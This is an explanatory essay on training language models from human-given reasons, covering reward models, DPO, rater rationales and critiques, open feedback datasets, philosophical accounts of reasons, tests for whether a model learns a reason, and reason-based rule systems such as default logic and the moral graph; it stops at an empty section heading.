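# Learning from human-given reasons: rationales, critiques and natural-language feedback

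## What do people supply when they give reasons instead of bare comparisons?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then train it further to make its answers more useful to people. Software can often check whether a sum or a computer program is right, but there is usually nothing to check an explanation, a letter or a poem against, so developers ask people to judge. They show a person, called a rater, two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. This procedure and the training that follows are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert explains the intuition in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People and models both find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write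 a good one.

In a bare comparison, the rater records only which output is better. Some projects also ask raters to explain their choice in a sentence or two, list what is wrong with an answer, or rewrite it. Researchers hope that a model trained on this text will learn what people care about. The main open question about these methods is whether the model does learn this or only gets better at predicting people's choices.

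### How comparisons train a model

Comparisons alone cannot grade an output that no rater has seen, so developers use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to build one. Developers start from a finished language model and add a layer that turns its internal representation of the end of the answer into a single number.

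No rater supplied such numbers, so something has to link scores to choices. The link is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap enters the formula, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, and a single score has no fixed meaning. The best reward model that Wang and colleagues trained produced scores between −33.5 and about 2.7 on one standard benchmark.

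Training uses the same formula to work back from raters' choices to scores. For each comparison, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice, and adjusts the model to reduce it. In the example, if the rater picks A, the penalty is 0.31 and the correction is mild. If the rater picks B, the penalty is 1.31 and the correction pushes the score gap 2.7 times as strongly in the opposite direction. Over thousands of comparisons, the scores settle where they best fit the choices.

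Once developers have a reward model, they no longer need a rater for every output. The language model generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. In a variant Wang and colleagues used, the algorithm draws four answers per prompt and compares each answer's score with the average of the other three. Another term penalizes drift from the starting model, because optimizing without this penalty tends to produce poorly written outputs that score well.

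Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, omits the separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but takes the score from the language model that is in training:

r(A) = β × log(probability of A now / probability of A before training)

Here β is a constant that controls how far training can move the model. If the chosen output has become twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, the gap between them is β × log 4. Training on a comparison widens that gap directly. It doesn't require generating and scoring new answers, so developers can use a fixed set of comparisons.

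### What a comparison leaves open

Both methods take a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected output as input. The rater's choice has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit of information, and it carries the full bit only if both results were equally likely beforehand. If the reward model already gave one output a 73% chance of being chosen, the rater's choice adds 0.84 bits on average.

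Many projects let raters grade the strength of their preference. Wang and colleagues offered six grades, from "much better" for the first output to "much better" for the second, which can carry up to 2.6 bits per comparison. Lambert notes that developers often reduce such scales to a winner and a loser before training. Even when developers keep the grades, the grades add only how much better one output is, not why.

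Suppose a rater picks one answer over another, and the chosen answer is longer, more accurate and better laid out. Any one of these properties, or any combination of them, could explain the choice, so there are seven candidate explanations for one recorded comparison. *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) describes this as a problem of credit assignment: many features of an example could be responsible for a person's verdict, and a learning algorithm needs a lot of data to work out which ones were. Comparisons in which the properties vary separately help rule out some explanations. But if the accurate answers are nearly always the longer ones, more data of the same kind will not help, because a reward model can predict the recorded choices from length about as well as from accuracy. Length is then a spurious feature,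 a property that goes along with the preferred outputs but is not why raters preferred them.

The single score also reflects many other things. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the rater's psychology and culture and the interface on the rater's screen.

### One pair of outputs, six records

The guidelines that Wang and colleagues gave their raters include two outputs for a prompt requesting a list of four actions that can increase oxygen emissions, marked with lower-case letters starting from D. The first output runs from "d." to "g." and recommends planting trees, growing algae, creating green spaces and keeping indoor plants. The second runs from "D." to "G." and lists photosynthesis, respiration, exercise and forestation, with the claim that faster respiration releases more oxygen. In the table, the comparison and the paraphrased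 rationale come from the guidelines. The other four entries are illustrations.

| Form | What the person supplies |
|---|---|
| Comparison | The first output is much better. |
| Highlighted span | In the second output: the marker "D." and the sentence on respiration. |
| Rationale | The prompt specified lower-case markers, and the second output has capitals. It also has its facts about respiration wrong and does not hang together. |
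| Critique | The response is slightly helpful. It gives four items, and planting forests is a sound suggestion. The markers are capitals, although the prompt asked for lower-case letters. Respiration and exercise use up oxygen, so items E and F are wrong. Photosynthesis is a process and not something a reader can do. Replace these three with practical steps such as growing algae. |
| Edit | d. Plant trees. e. Protect standing forests. f. Grow algae in ponds. g. Keep plants indoors. |
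| Passing remark | Small letters, please. And since when does jogging make oxygen? |

The comparison records which answer is preferred and how strongly. Under the guidelines, a correct answer is graded "much better" than a wrong one, and an answer that follows all the instructions is also graded "much better" than one that disregards them. Either fault alone would therefore have produced the same record.

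Highlighting adds information about where the problem is, but a mark on "D." does not show whether the letter or its case is wrong. Zaidan and colleagues found a clearer example of this ambiguity when several people highlighted evidence in film reviews. One person used a sentence beginning "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as evidence for a positive verdict, and another highlighted part of the same sentence as evidence for a negative one.

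A rationale is a rater's written reason for a comparison or label. In it, the rater states the property and often the standard behind it. Here the standard is that the prompt asked for lower case. That standard also applies to other prompts that ask for a particular format, but it gives no reason to favour lower case where nobody asked for it. Rationales can also contain little information. For a different pair, a model justification in the same guidelines reads in part, "the style and formatting of the better response is preferred", which identifies an aspect of the answer but not what was good about it.

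A critique describes what is right or wrong with an output, often with advice on how to improve it. The one in the table follows the format that Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) set for raters in *HelpSteer3*, who had to write 50 to 250 words, beginning with a verdict on how helpful the response was. The researchers argue for free text because a low score for factual correctness does not show where the mistake is, especially in an answer of several thousand words.

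A critique also needs no second output, so a rater can use it to ask for something that no candidate offers. This is useful because candidates are often similar. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare the situation to asking a person who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, to choose between an apple and a banana. They tested 21 language models on everyday prompts and scored the answers on two dimensions that researchers use to map differences in values across the world. In 60 to 80% of cases, a set of four answers contained none that leaned towards the traditional end of the first dimension, or towards economic and physical security on the second. A rater who wanted such an answer could not have expressed that by choosing among the four. Zhang and colleagues' solution is to generate more varied candidates, but a written critique could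 also convey the preference.

An edit provides a better answer, and comparing it with the original shows which words changed. When the editor works from a critique, the result is called a refinement. But an edit doesn't show why the editor made each change. Early in the HelpSteer3 collection, Wang and colleagues found that editors often ignored the critique they were given and changed what they thought needed changing. Every editor also had to summarize their changes, and the researchers later used these summaries to work out which critiques the editor had applied.

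The passing remark takes the user almost no effort and comes from someone with a real use for the answer, but it is the hardest of the six to interpret. It has no fixed scale and no second output for comparison, and the complaint may be about this answer or the whole conversation. PRISM, an earlier dataset, collected open comments after a conversation ended. Zhang and colleagues quote one: "it was missing asking me questions, a conversation is a back and forth". A thumbs-up or thumbs-down could not have conveyed that, though the comment does not identify the turn at which the model should have asked a question.

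*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, defines all these forms of feedback as values of a function h(x, y₁, …, yₙ), where x is the input and the y's are one or more outputs. Comparisons and rationales of this kind take two outputs, while a critique, an edit or a remark can take one. The function may return a number, a ranking or a piece of text. Simpler returns are easier to collect and to train on, but they carry less information. The survey gives the example of a summary that leaves out half of its source's point. A relevance score of 0.7 shows that something is wrong, while the comment "Misses the ethical concerns" identifies the problem. The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for text, so anyone who collects reasons must also find a way to turn them into a training signal.

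### From highlighted phrases to written feedback

As early as 2007, Zaidan and colleagues used people's reasons to train a program that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. One of them went through 1,800 reviews whose verdicts were already known and highlighted the phrases that supported each verdict. They called these phrases rationales, a word that later work also uses for reasons written in full sentences. For every highlighted phrase, they made a copy of the review without it and required the classifier to be less confident of the verdict on the copy than on the original, by a set margin. At the largest training size, accuracy on 200 held-out reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. The test set was small and one person did nearly all the highlighting, but the experiment established a pattern that later methods repeat, in which a reason becomes an additional constraint on what the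 model may learn. *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) treated the highlighting itself as behaviour to model, so that a rater's choice of phrases became evidence about the rule the model was meant to learn.

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected written explanations as well as highlights. It used an existing collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers saw a pair and its label, highlighted the words that mattered, and then wrote an explanation. For "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", one wrote: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." The crowdworkers were justifying a label that someone else had chosen, so their explanations are arguments for an answer rather than reports of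 how they reached one. The researchers sent 11% of the explanations back for rewriting because they followed stock templates such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]", which are hardly arguments.

An experiment by Camburu and colleagues shows why reasons attracted interest, since a shortcut that often gave the right label rarely gave a correct explanation. Earlier work had found that a program could often guess the label from the second sentence alone, because certain words tended to go with certain labels. Camburu and colleagues gave a model only that sentence. On 100 test pairs it found the right label 66 times, but when they trained it to write explanations, only about 7 were correct by the researchers' own grading.

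Forerunners of written feedback on language model outputs include a 2017 project in which people commented on a question-answering system's answers. It became a distinct line of work in 2022, when Scheurer and colleagues asked people to comment on machine-written summaries and had a language model rewrite the summaries accordingly. Industry has made little use of the approach. In his lecture, Lambert groups written critiques with other alternatives to pairwise comparison, describing them as signals that are richer, harder to collect and "not often used extensively in practice".

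### Open datasets

Companies seldom publish the human judgments they buy. As of 2026, Lambert writes, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Research on human-given reasons therefore relies on a few public datasets, three of them from the chip company NVIDIA and one from Meta.

Wang and colleagues believed HelpSteer2-Preference to be the first open dataset to combine general-purpose comparisons with reasons written by people. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), is more than four times as large and adds science, programming and 13 languages other than English, with raters who had a relevant degree, work experience or language skills. It shares its prompts and outputs with HelpSteer3, the collection of critiques and edits, so the same pair of outputs can have a comparison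 with a short rationale, several critiques of each output and sometimes an edit. Both 2025 projects forbade raters to use language models for help, unlike datasets such as UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 wrote the ratings and the reasons. Community Alignment (Zhang and colleagues) is the largest of the four. About two thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English, and every prompt comes with four candidate answers.

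| Dataset | What raters judged | What they wrote | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | 7,118 pairs after filtering | 24,698 rationales, about four sentences each; the count includes tied pairs | 3–5 per pair |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 pairs | A rationale of 10–50 words with each comparison | 3–5 per pair, over 6,400 in all |
| HelpSteer3 (2025) | 81,642 outputs | Critiques of 50–250 words; edits of 14,461 outputs, with change summaries | 3–5 per task, over 7,000 in all |
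| Community Alignment (2025) | 233,319 comparisons | An explanation for 44% of comparisons | 3,603 in five countries |

The datasets differ in whose reasons they keep. In all three HelpSteer collections, the researchers kept the three judgments per item that agreed most closely and dropped items on which even those three differed widely, so the remaining reasons come mostly from people who reached similar verdicts. Zhang and colleagues kept each rater's choices separate and had at least ten people judge each of 2,582 prompts, which makes their data the better source for studying how reasons differ between people.

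Wang and colleagues had a language model classify what raters discussed in 6,618 rationales from HelpSteer2-Preference, one per pair of responses. Helpfulness came up in 77.5% of them, correctness in 61.4%, coherence or clarity in 30.3% and length in 23.6%. Stylistic qualities such as friendliness or humour came up in only 5.9%, and agreement with the user's own views or style in 1.4%, although earlier studies had found that both substantially influence human judgments. Wang and colleagues attribute these low rates to their guidelines, which told raters to put instruction-following and correctness first. The guidelines may have changed how raters chose, or only what they thought worth writing down, and counting topics in the rationales cannot show which.

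## What would show that a model has learned a reason and not only a preference?

The reasons that raters write down may differ from the ones that moved them, and both may differ from what makes one output better than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, for which a person in fact acts. Its example is a tax on sugary drinks. The tax may help reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it and may also be the government's motivating reason. But the government may instead act because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. If ministers then say they acted for the sake of children's health, they misreport their motive, even though they give a good argument for the tax.

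A rater can also misstate why they chose an answer without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose a rater picks the longer of two answers because its length makes it look thorough, but writes that it is more accurate. That rationale does not give the reason that moved the rater, and it gives a normative reason only if the longer answer is in fact more accurate. Some causes of a choice are not considerations. The order of the answers on the screen, for example, may help explain why a rater picked one, but no rater would count that order in an answer's favour.

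A claim that a model has learned people's reasons can mean several things. A model that has learned motivating reasons predicts people's choices, including the bad ones. A model that has learned stated reasons writes the same reasons that raters write. A model that has learned normative reasons will sometimes contradict the raters. For example, a rater may choose a medical answer because she wrongly believes it gives the correct dose. A model that applies her standard, correctness, to the facts picks the other answer. This lowers its outcome accuracy, the share of cases in which it picks the output that people picked.

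Philosophers disagree about whether someone in this rater's position has a normative reason for her choice. In a well-known case, a man orders a gin and tonic and receives a glass of petrol with ice. Objectivists hold that he has no normative reason to drink it, because only the facts count. Perspectivists hold that his reasonable belief that it is a gin and tonic gives him one. Even a perspectivist would not want a model to repeat the wrong dose, so when the rater's choice conflicts with her standard, developers have to decide which to train on.

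### The deflationary argument

A sceptic can reply that these distinctions make no difference to a language model. The argument has three premises:

1. Training on human judgments only makes preferred outputs likelier.
2. A rationale can affect this training only by narrowing down which reward function, or rule for scoring outputs, fits people's choices.
3. Anything that narrows down the reward function is information about preferences.

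If all three are true, a rationale is simply more information about preferences, and "learning reasons" is another name for predicting preferences well.

A small calculation shows why the second premise is appealing. Suppose again that the more accurate answer is always the longer one, and that an output's score is a × accuracy + b × length. If the two answers differ by one step on each measure and raters choose the more accurate one 95% of the time, the score gap is 3, so a + b = 3. The table shows three reward functions that meet this condition, and what each predicts for a new pair in which the more accurate answer is one step shorter.

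| Weight on accuracy (a) | Weight on length (b) | Recorded pairs: chance that the accurate, longer answer wins | New pair: chance that the accurate, shorter answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% |

The rationale "it is more accurate" selects the top row. That is a large gain from a few words, but enough comparisons of the new kind would have selected the same row. The sceptic concludes that the rationale only replaced those comparisons.

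*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges the assumptions behind this argument. It calls the general outlook preferentism, the view that preferences represent human values adequately, that rational people maximize the satisfaction of their preferences, and that AI systems should match those preferences. This outlook is common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most leave values undefined and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

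The first premise fairly describes the goal of training, but many different computations can reach that goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that nobody can identify qualities such as novelty and helpfulness from an output alone. A reader has to compare a research paper's contributions with what the field already knows to judge whether it is novel, and an observer has to work out what someone was trying to do to judge whether an action helped them. A model might make helpful answers more likely by estimating the user's goal, or by favouring a polite tone that usually accompanies helpful answers. Both would satisfy the first premise, so satisfying it doesn't show which one the model has learned.

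The second premise is that some reward function fits people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that sometimes none does, because people have values that they cannot measure on one scale. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, an extra hundred dollars in one country would settle the choice, and for most people it would not. A single score cannot represent this, because when two options have equal scores, any increase in one score makes that option preferred. In a rationale, a person can explain that one country offers freedom and the other security, and that she cannot rank them.

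*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), which discusses Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal, agrees that choices reveal little in such cases. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer it, or may simply have had to go somewhere, and a record of the trip looks the same either way. But the paper also predicts that preference-based methods will remain important, partly because data on people's behaviour are so abundant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that in narrow contexts such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving homework problems, people usually know how to weigh one value against another, and a single score can represent the result. Much of what raters do is of this kind. When a rater compares two solutions to a homework problem, the second premise is reasonable, and a rationale may well only indicate the weights.

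A rationale can do more than stand in for some number of comparisons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A plausible reward function values apples more than oranges, but a function that gives a value of one to exactly this sequence of purchases and zero to any other fits just as well. They also cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that preferring simpler explanations does not solve the problem and cannot even rule out that people consistently choose the opposite of what they want. Observing more choices does not remove such possibilities unless researchers add assumptions about how people choose. A rationale can supply evidence for those assumptions, although a sceptic can still say that it does so by helping to select a reward function.

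The argument then depends on what "preferences" means in the third premise. If it means the choices people actually made, the premise is false. When a rater chooses an answer because it "gives the correct dose" and the dose turns out to be wrong, the rationale is evidence against the rater's own choice. If it means the choices people would make with full information in every possible situation, the premise is more plausible, but the argument then does little to erase the difference between learning a reason and learning a preference. To predict all those choices, a model would have to favour accuracy over length whenever the two conflict and stop doing so whenever accuracy did not matter, which is most of what anyone could want from a model that had learned the reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as only a partial solution. People's values can change without correcting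 a mistake, and people can come to prefer what an oppressive or addictive environment offers them, so more information does not determine which of those preferences should count.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a human decision in three stages: evaluate, commensurate, decide. A person choosing between two answers would first judge each on criteria such as accuracy and clarity, then weigh those judgments against each other in context, leaving some options unranked if necessary, and then choose. A preference comparison records only the final choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that the earlier stages can be recovered from decisions alone, and suggest drawing on what language models have learned from human text. They have not built such a system, and their three stages describe how people decide rather than how to train a model.

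The deflationary argument therefore describes the training objective correctly and may be right about narrow tasks, but it doesn't establish what any particular model has learned. To find out, researchers need cases where a model that learned the reason would behave differently from one that learned a substitute.

### Four tests

Raters who compared the two lists of ways to increase oxygen rejected the second partly because it used capital letters as markers when the user had asked for lower-case ones. The table defines four tests based on that reason.

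| Test | What the experimenter changes | What to expect if the model has learned the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feature test | Replaces the capitals in the rejected list with lower-case letters and alters nothing else. Separately, makes the list longer and leaves the letters alone. | The verdict moves towards the list when the letters change, and not when the length does. |
| Transfer test | Uses a prompt that requests Roman numerals, and another that requests no particular format. | The model favours Roman numerals for one prompt and has no liking for lower case on the other. |
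| Defeat test | Makes the correctly marked list dangerous to follow. Separately, has the user withdraw the request for lower case. | The dangerous list loses despite its markers. After the withdrawal, the markers make no difference. |
| Stated-reason test | Has the model write its reason before its verdict, then edits the reason. | The model's own reason matches the raters', and editing it changes the verdict. |

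A preference predictor forecasts which output people will choose, whatever it relies on. It can pass the feature test if its training data included pairs in which format and length varied separately. In the earlier calculation, the reward function with all its weight on accuracy would pass an equivalent test, and the one with all its weight on length would fail. Formatting is easy to test because an experimenter can change a letter and nothing else. Correcting a false claim usually also changes the answer's length and wording, which makes the result harder to interpret.

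A model that only likes lower-case letters would also pass the feature test, and the transfer test is meant to detect such a model. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, etiquette favours shaking hands with a new acquaintance in Britain and kissing them on both cheeks in some other countries. Someone who has learned to follow local etiquette, and not just to shake hands, can apply the reason abroad. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect reward models to transfer poorly, because raters' judgments concern one kind of task and are unlikely to hold beyond it. But a predictor trained on hundreds of formatting requests could handle the next one because it resembles them. Success is therefore stronger evidence that a model has learned a reason when the task is less like the training data.

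The defeat test covers both reasons that are outweighed and reasons that stop counting. Philosophers call most reasons pro tanto, meaning that they count to some extent and can lose to others. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. Even if the embarrassment matters more, the joke's being funny still counts in favor of telling it. Likewise, if two lists are equally dangerous, the one with the right markers is still better. But if the user withdraws the request, the markers no longer count at all.

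A reward function with fixed weights can represent one reason outweighing another, for example by adding 3 points for the right format and subtracting 5 for danger. It cannot represent a reason being cancelled, because the 3 points would have to disappear when the user changes her mind. Modern reward models do not have this restriction because they read the whole conversation, so a predictor with suitable training data could pass both halves of the test.

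The feature, transfer and defeat tests all use only verdicts. For any finite list of verdicts that contains no cycle (such as A over B, B over C and C over A), some reward function reproduces the whole list, so no result on these tests can rule out a sufficiently good preference predictor. The tests can still expose models that rely on a substitute for the reason. When a model succeeds on unfamiliar cases after seeing few comparisons, it is less likely to be relying on such a substitute.

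The stated-reason test looks at how a model reached its verdict. It works on judge models, which write out their reasons before their verdict, but not on ordinary reward models. Researchers can measure rationale consistency, the share of people's stated reasons that the judge model also states. A preference predictor that has also trained on rationales could score well on this measure while choosing by length and writing about accuracy. Editing the reason can reveal this. If the model writes that the first answer is more accurate and an experimenter changes "first" to "second", the verdict should switch to the second answer. This shows that the written reason affects the verdict, but a model that goes along with any text placed before its verdict would also pass. The feature test is needed to show that the written reason depends on the answers.

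Researchers also have to choose a standard for the tests. The matching half of the stated-reason test uses raters' rationales, which limits it to stated reasons. To test for normative reasons, someone has to decide which considerations really count in favour of an answer, and raters may have got that wrong.

### Reasons as rules that a correction can change

Reasons can also be stored outside the trained network, where people can read and change them. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for reinforcement learning agents. In its example, a simulated agent earns its reward for delivering a package as fast as possible across a narrow bridge between two shores. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent steps onto a part of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that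 person into the water.

Baum and colleagues leave the agent's delivery reward unchanged and add a filter that removes impermissible actions before the agent chooses. They object that the usual approach, adding a reward for moral behaviour, requires a number for the moral quality of each action and produces behaviour without a justification anyone could examine.

The filter uses a logic that the philosopher John Horty developed in his 2012 book *Reasons as Defaults*. A default is a rule that supports a conclusion unless something overrides it. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates this with Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. One default supports the conclusion that he is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, and another supports the opposite conclusion because he is a Republican. If the Quaker default has priority, the logic yields only the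 conclusion that he is a pacifist. Horty treats the premise of a default as a reason and its conclusion as the action that the reason supports.

Baum and colleagues' agent can learn two such rules:

- Wait rule: if a person is on the bridge, wait.
- Rescue rule: if a person is drowning, rescue them.

The two duties conflict when one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge between the agent and the water. The system adds to its description of the situation that the agent cannot both wait and rescue. It then looks for a set of rules that the agent can consistently act on. Horty calls a rule triggered if the facts satisfy its premise. A rule is conflicted if its conclusion contradicts the facts and the conclusions already adopted, and defeated if its conclusion contradicts that of a triggered rule with higher priority. A rule binds the agent if it is triggered and neither conflicted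 nor defeated. The agent may act on a set of rules only if the rules that bind under that set are exactly the rules in it.

Suppose the agent has learned both rules but no priority between them. If it adopts the wait rule alone, that rule binds and the rescue rule is conflicted, so the set qualifies. The rescue rule alone qualifies for the same reason. Adopting both produces a contradiction, so neither binds. Adopting neither also fails, because both premises hold and nothing blocks either rule. The agent therefore picks at random between the two sets that qualify.

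Suppose it picks the wait rule. The filter removes the step down towards the drowning person and permits the other moves, and the agent stays where it is. A "moral judge", which may be a person or a program, then issues a correction saying that the agent should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. This correction contains an action and a reason. If the agent had no rescue rule, the system would create one from them. Since the agent already has the rule, the system only records that the rescue rule takes priority over the wait rule.

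| Rules adopted | Rules that bind before the correction | Rules that bind after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | None |
| Rescue | Rescue | Rescue |
| Both | None | None |

After the correction, the triggered rescue rule defeats the wait rule. Only the rescue rule now qualifies, so the agent goes to help. When someone is on the bridge and nobody is drowning, the agent still waits.

The second premise of the deflationary argument does not apply to this agent, because the judge's reason changes a rule and leaves the reward function as it was. The design also meets much of what the tests require. The rules depend only on the facts in their premises, apply wherever those facts recur and give way to higher-priority rules. The recorded reason is also the one that restricts the agent's actions.

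The agent meets these requirements partly because its designers label people in advance as drowning or standing on the bridge, and specify which movements count as waiting or rescuing. An agent that judged essays would need similar labels for accuracy and clarity, and most of the difficulty is in recognizing those properties.

The priorities are also crude, because the rescue rule outranks the wait rule whether the agent would push one person off the bridge or five, unless someone defines a separate label for each case. This version of the logic also doesn't allow one fact to cancel another's force, as when a lifeguard has already reached the swimmer. Horty's book extends the logic to such cases, but *The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty, 2016) still lists cancellation among the topics that earlier work treated incompletely or not at all. It also lists accrual, which is how several reasons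 combine to support one action.

Corrections from different people may conflict too. If another judge later says the agent should have waited because someone was on the bridge, the same procedure records that the wait rule outranks the rescue rule. Each rule would then outrank the other, which the logic does not permit. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work and plan to begin with an automatic judge that never contradicts itself.

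*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes the first working version with such a judge. In simulated bridge worlds, the agent learned rules from corrections and acted on them. The experiments show that the mechanism works when a program with fixed rules gives the feedback, but not how well it would work with human judges. Even correct learning does not guarantee good conduct. Baum and colleagues distinguish actions supported by the agent's own reasons from actions supported by the reasons that actually apply, and the two coincide only if the judge teaches good reasons.

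### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) of the Meaning Alignment Institute also store reasons in a form that people can read, but they collect them from many people and let those people decide which should take precedence. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion expresses something the person cares about for its own sake.

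The study had 500 participants, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used.

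GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what a chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a slogan, it asked what good the slogan was meant to protect, or asked for a time when the participant had lived by that value. It summarized the result on a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to when choosing, which the participant could edit. For the abortion question, the criteria included details that a label like "pro-choice" would have hidden, such as whether the reply helps the girl make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and whether it helps her find people with more wisdom and life experience.

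To decide between cards, Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. Participants read three stories each and said whether the person had become wiser. "Wiser" meant that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against other concerns, so the person no longer needs the old value in that context. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one and labelled it with the context, such as advising someone in distress. These arrows form the moral graph. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm originally designed for web pages, which passes votes along the arrows. If one participant considers A wiser than B and another considers D wiser than A, both votes count towards D.

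Participants took a median of 15 minutes to complete the process, and 97% arrived at a values card. The final graph had 85 distinct values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle. 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% considered their value's position in the graph fair. Klingefjord and colleagues also looked at 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The value that came up most often in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the ranking as more people voted, although it slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. The researchers take this as a sign that the method can bring out relevant experience without selecting experts beforehand.

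They also checked whether values carried over to other questions. Participants saw cards that other people had written, some for the same question as theirs and some for a different one, and selected those that would be wise to apply to their own question. They selected 38.2% of the cards written for the same question and 38.3% of those written for a different one. This result is weaker than it looks because the software had already chosen the cards that most resembled each participant's own value, so irrelevant cards were less likely to appear.

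The votes on wisdom have a similar weakness, because GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of value seem a plausible gain in wisdom, and a participant may have agreed because the story was convincing. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much a persuasive story could sway people. They also note that their sample was entirely American, and that a value suitable for a human adviser may not suit a machine in the same role. In about 4% of cases, two values conflicted and participants found none that balanced them, so the graph did not resolve the conflict.

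Even so, the moral graph preserves the context of people's reasons, which a summary can easily lose. The similarly titled *Beyond Preferences* (2026) also begins with people's justifications, but it has a language model merge several of them into a single principle, with instructions to state the common idea and leave out the contextual details of each justification. Without that context, it is hard to tell when the principle should yield. In the moral graph, every arrow applies to a stated context, so the same value can rank high for someone in distress and lower for someone who wants facts.

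Klingefjord and colleagues left training to future work, so none of this yet shows that a model can learn from the graph. They suggest two methods. Raters or a language model could score answers by how well they fit the highest-ranked value for the context. Alternatively, developers could write an answer for each value, order the answers by the values' positions in the graph, and train a reward model on the resulting pairs. Both methods would turn the readable criteria into scores or comparisons before they reached the model, so the deflationary argument would apply again.

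## What does a written rationale add to a comparison?

The simplest way to use a rationale is to train a model to write it along with the choice. Two studies from 2024 did this and got opposite results. In one, training on rationales written by a language model cut the number of comparisons needed to reach a given quality to about a third. In the other, a judge model trained to write people's rationales picked the better answer less often than one trained only to give the choice.

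### A loss with a term for the reason

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, start from DPO, which scores an answer by how much more probable training has made it. They treat the choice and the rationale as one joint event, whose probability is a product:

P(choice and rationale) = P(choice) × P(rationale, given the choice)

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, which gives the penalty for one training example:

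penalty = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − γ × log P(rationale, given the prompt, both answers and the choice)

The first term is ordinary DPO, where r is the DPO score and σ stands for the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a score gap into a probability. The second term is ordinary language-model training. It trains the model to predict the recorded rationale from the prompt, both answers and which answer won, and the penalty falls as the model gives that rationale a higher probability. The constant γ sets how much the rationale counts. Just and colleagues used γ = 2 in their main experiments, and values from 1 to 10 gave broadly similar results.

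Before training, both scores are zero, so the first term is 0.69. Suppose the rationale has 60 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model gives each a probability of one half. The second term is then 2 × 41.6, or about 83. Much of that penalty concerns wording, but the rationale still gives the model much more to fit than the comparison alone.

The second term takes the choice as given, so the model never has to use its rationale to choose. A model that chooses responses by length but writes rationales about accuracy could therefore still have a low penalty on both terms. After training, the model answers prompts without writing rationales, so the training rationales can affect its answers only because both terms adjust the same weights.

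### The argument from information theory

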